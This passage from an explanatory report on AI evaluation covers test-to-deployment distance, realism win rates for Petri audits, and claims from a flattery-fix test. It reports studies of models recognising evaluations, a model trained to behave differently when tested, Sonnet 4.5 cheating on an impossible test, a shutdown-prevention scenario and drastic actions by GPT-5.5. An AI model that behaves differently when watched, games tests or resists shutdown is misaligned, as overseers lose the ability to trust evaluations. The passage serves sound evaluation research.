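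Sorting the results by kind of change gives failure rates of 1.5% for chat and 14.5% with tools, which is the pattern the developer needs to know about. Sorting by distance band alone would hide this pattern. With the boundaries set earlier, the failure rate is 1% in the near band, 14% in the middle band and an average of 8.5% in the far band, so a reader might conclude that the fix weakens at middling distances and then partly recovers.

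The problem is probably that this distance mostly tracks topic. A second measure might have revealed this before the tests began. For example, activations recorded before the fix might have placed the prompts with tools much further away than the new topics. But no set of measures will capture every relevant difference, so Lin and colleagues assume a strength for the unmeasured differences and compute a bound on how badly a model could then perform. The bound depends on the assumed strength, but reporting it is more honest than treating the measured distance as complete.

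### From the test to deployment

The distances so far are between the training data and the tests. A developer also wants the results to hold for real users, so it has to report a second distance, between the tests and the inputs the model receives in deployment. A test can be far from the data used to train the fix simply because it is unlike anything a user would send.

Tests may also differ from deployment in ways that reveal them as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from deployment. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked about the source of each. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each company outperformed that company's older ones. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider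 the question unprompted or act on its answer.

A model can also distinguish evaluation from deployment without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

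Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, though the direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites work in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to act differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave during tests as it did with real users. A developer with the weights could try the same on an assistant whose behaviour has been fixed.

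### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned the distance from deployment into a number. Their work, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, concerns audits by Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the environment while another model is tested. A judge model sees one audit transcript and one real transcript and has to decide which is more realistic. Repeating this with *N* real transcripts gives

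realism win rate = (comparisons in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic) / *N*.

The experiment consisted of 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten for each of five scenarios. In every scenario, the user asked for a bug fix and told the model not to change the tests, one of which was impossible to pass honestly. The judge compared each audit with 25 transcripts of the first author's coding sessions. Ordinary Petri audits had an average win rate of 4.6%. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%, and the judge flagged the scenario as "too clean" much less often.

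Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate on the tests did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring for older audits, but Kissane and colleagues call the finding preliminary. A model might also change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that the users are real.

Real materials helped little when the scenario itself was suspicious. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the instructions raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests when it compared them with other real ones. The target win rate for an unusual request should therefore be the rate at which equally unusual real transcripts win, rather than 50%.

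Lim and Neo use this kind of calibration. They cut a real coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it towards the situation they want to test. In 90 such audits, the win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits written from scratch. The match is close partly because each transcript opens with genuine text, which may sway the judge. The 90 audits also came from only ten sessions. Even so, the method would suit test R. A tester could take a real session about an export feature and add the false claim that all the feature's tests pass.

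Making a test more realistic can change more than whether it looks like a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message, revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and send the most realistic one. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

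Revising the audits to be more realistic made them longer, more gradual and less blunt. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had mostly been drastic action in response to blatant wrongdoing, which the revised audits seldom contained. A developer who makes a test more realistic should therefore measure its distance from the data used to train the fix again.

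In the four-cell test, the developer should compute the win rate for each cell separately. If the prompts with tools looked much more artificial than the chat prompts, some of the thirteen-point difference might come from the assistant recognising a test. The real transcripts should ideally come from the same assistant, because Li and colleagues found that how real a transcript looks depends on which model wrote it. All six judges in that comparison rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment.

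### What a developer and an outsider can claim

A report of the flattery test could use the following form. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | All 3,000 prompts in the fix data, without replies |
| Changes tested | Topic, tools, and both together |
| Measures | Embedding distance to the nearest prompt; activation distance before the fix, with model, layer and settings |
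| Random-split baseline | Typical distance 0.08; 95% within 0.15 |
| Bands | Near to 0.15, middle to 0.40, far beyond; set before the first run |
| Controls | Similar lengths; faults found when asked neutrally |
| Failures | For each cell and band, before and after the fix, with the number of prompts |
| Realism | Win rate for each cell and for comparable real transcripts |

With this record, a developer can claim that the fixed assistant failed on 1–2% of chat prompts, including prompts on a new topic at a distance of 0.45, and on 14–15% of prompts with tools. The developer should not claim that the fix "works up to 0.45", because the assistant failed more often on essay prompts with tools at a distance of only 0.25. The developer also cannot call the software prompts new to the model without searching the earlier training data.

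Someone who can only query a model doesn't have the data used for the fix, so they can't measure a test input's distance from it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, acknowledges that nobody outside the company can directly determine whether a test item lies outside a closed model's training distribution. It instead compares the model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar items. A drop in performance could mean that the items are unfamiliar, or just that they are harder.

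Outsiders can still run most of the procedure. They can start from a request that the assistant handles honestly, change one thing at a time, and report how far each new prompt is from the original. They can also continue public transcripts, as Lim and Neo did, although a newer model may have trained on them. Their claim is then about the assistant's behaviour rather than its training, for example that it reported the faults in 99% of essays in chat and in 86% when it also had tools. A developer that sees this result can measure how far the failing prompts are from its training data.
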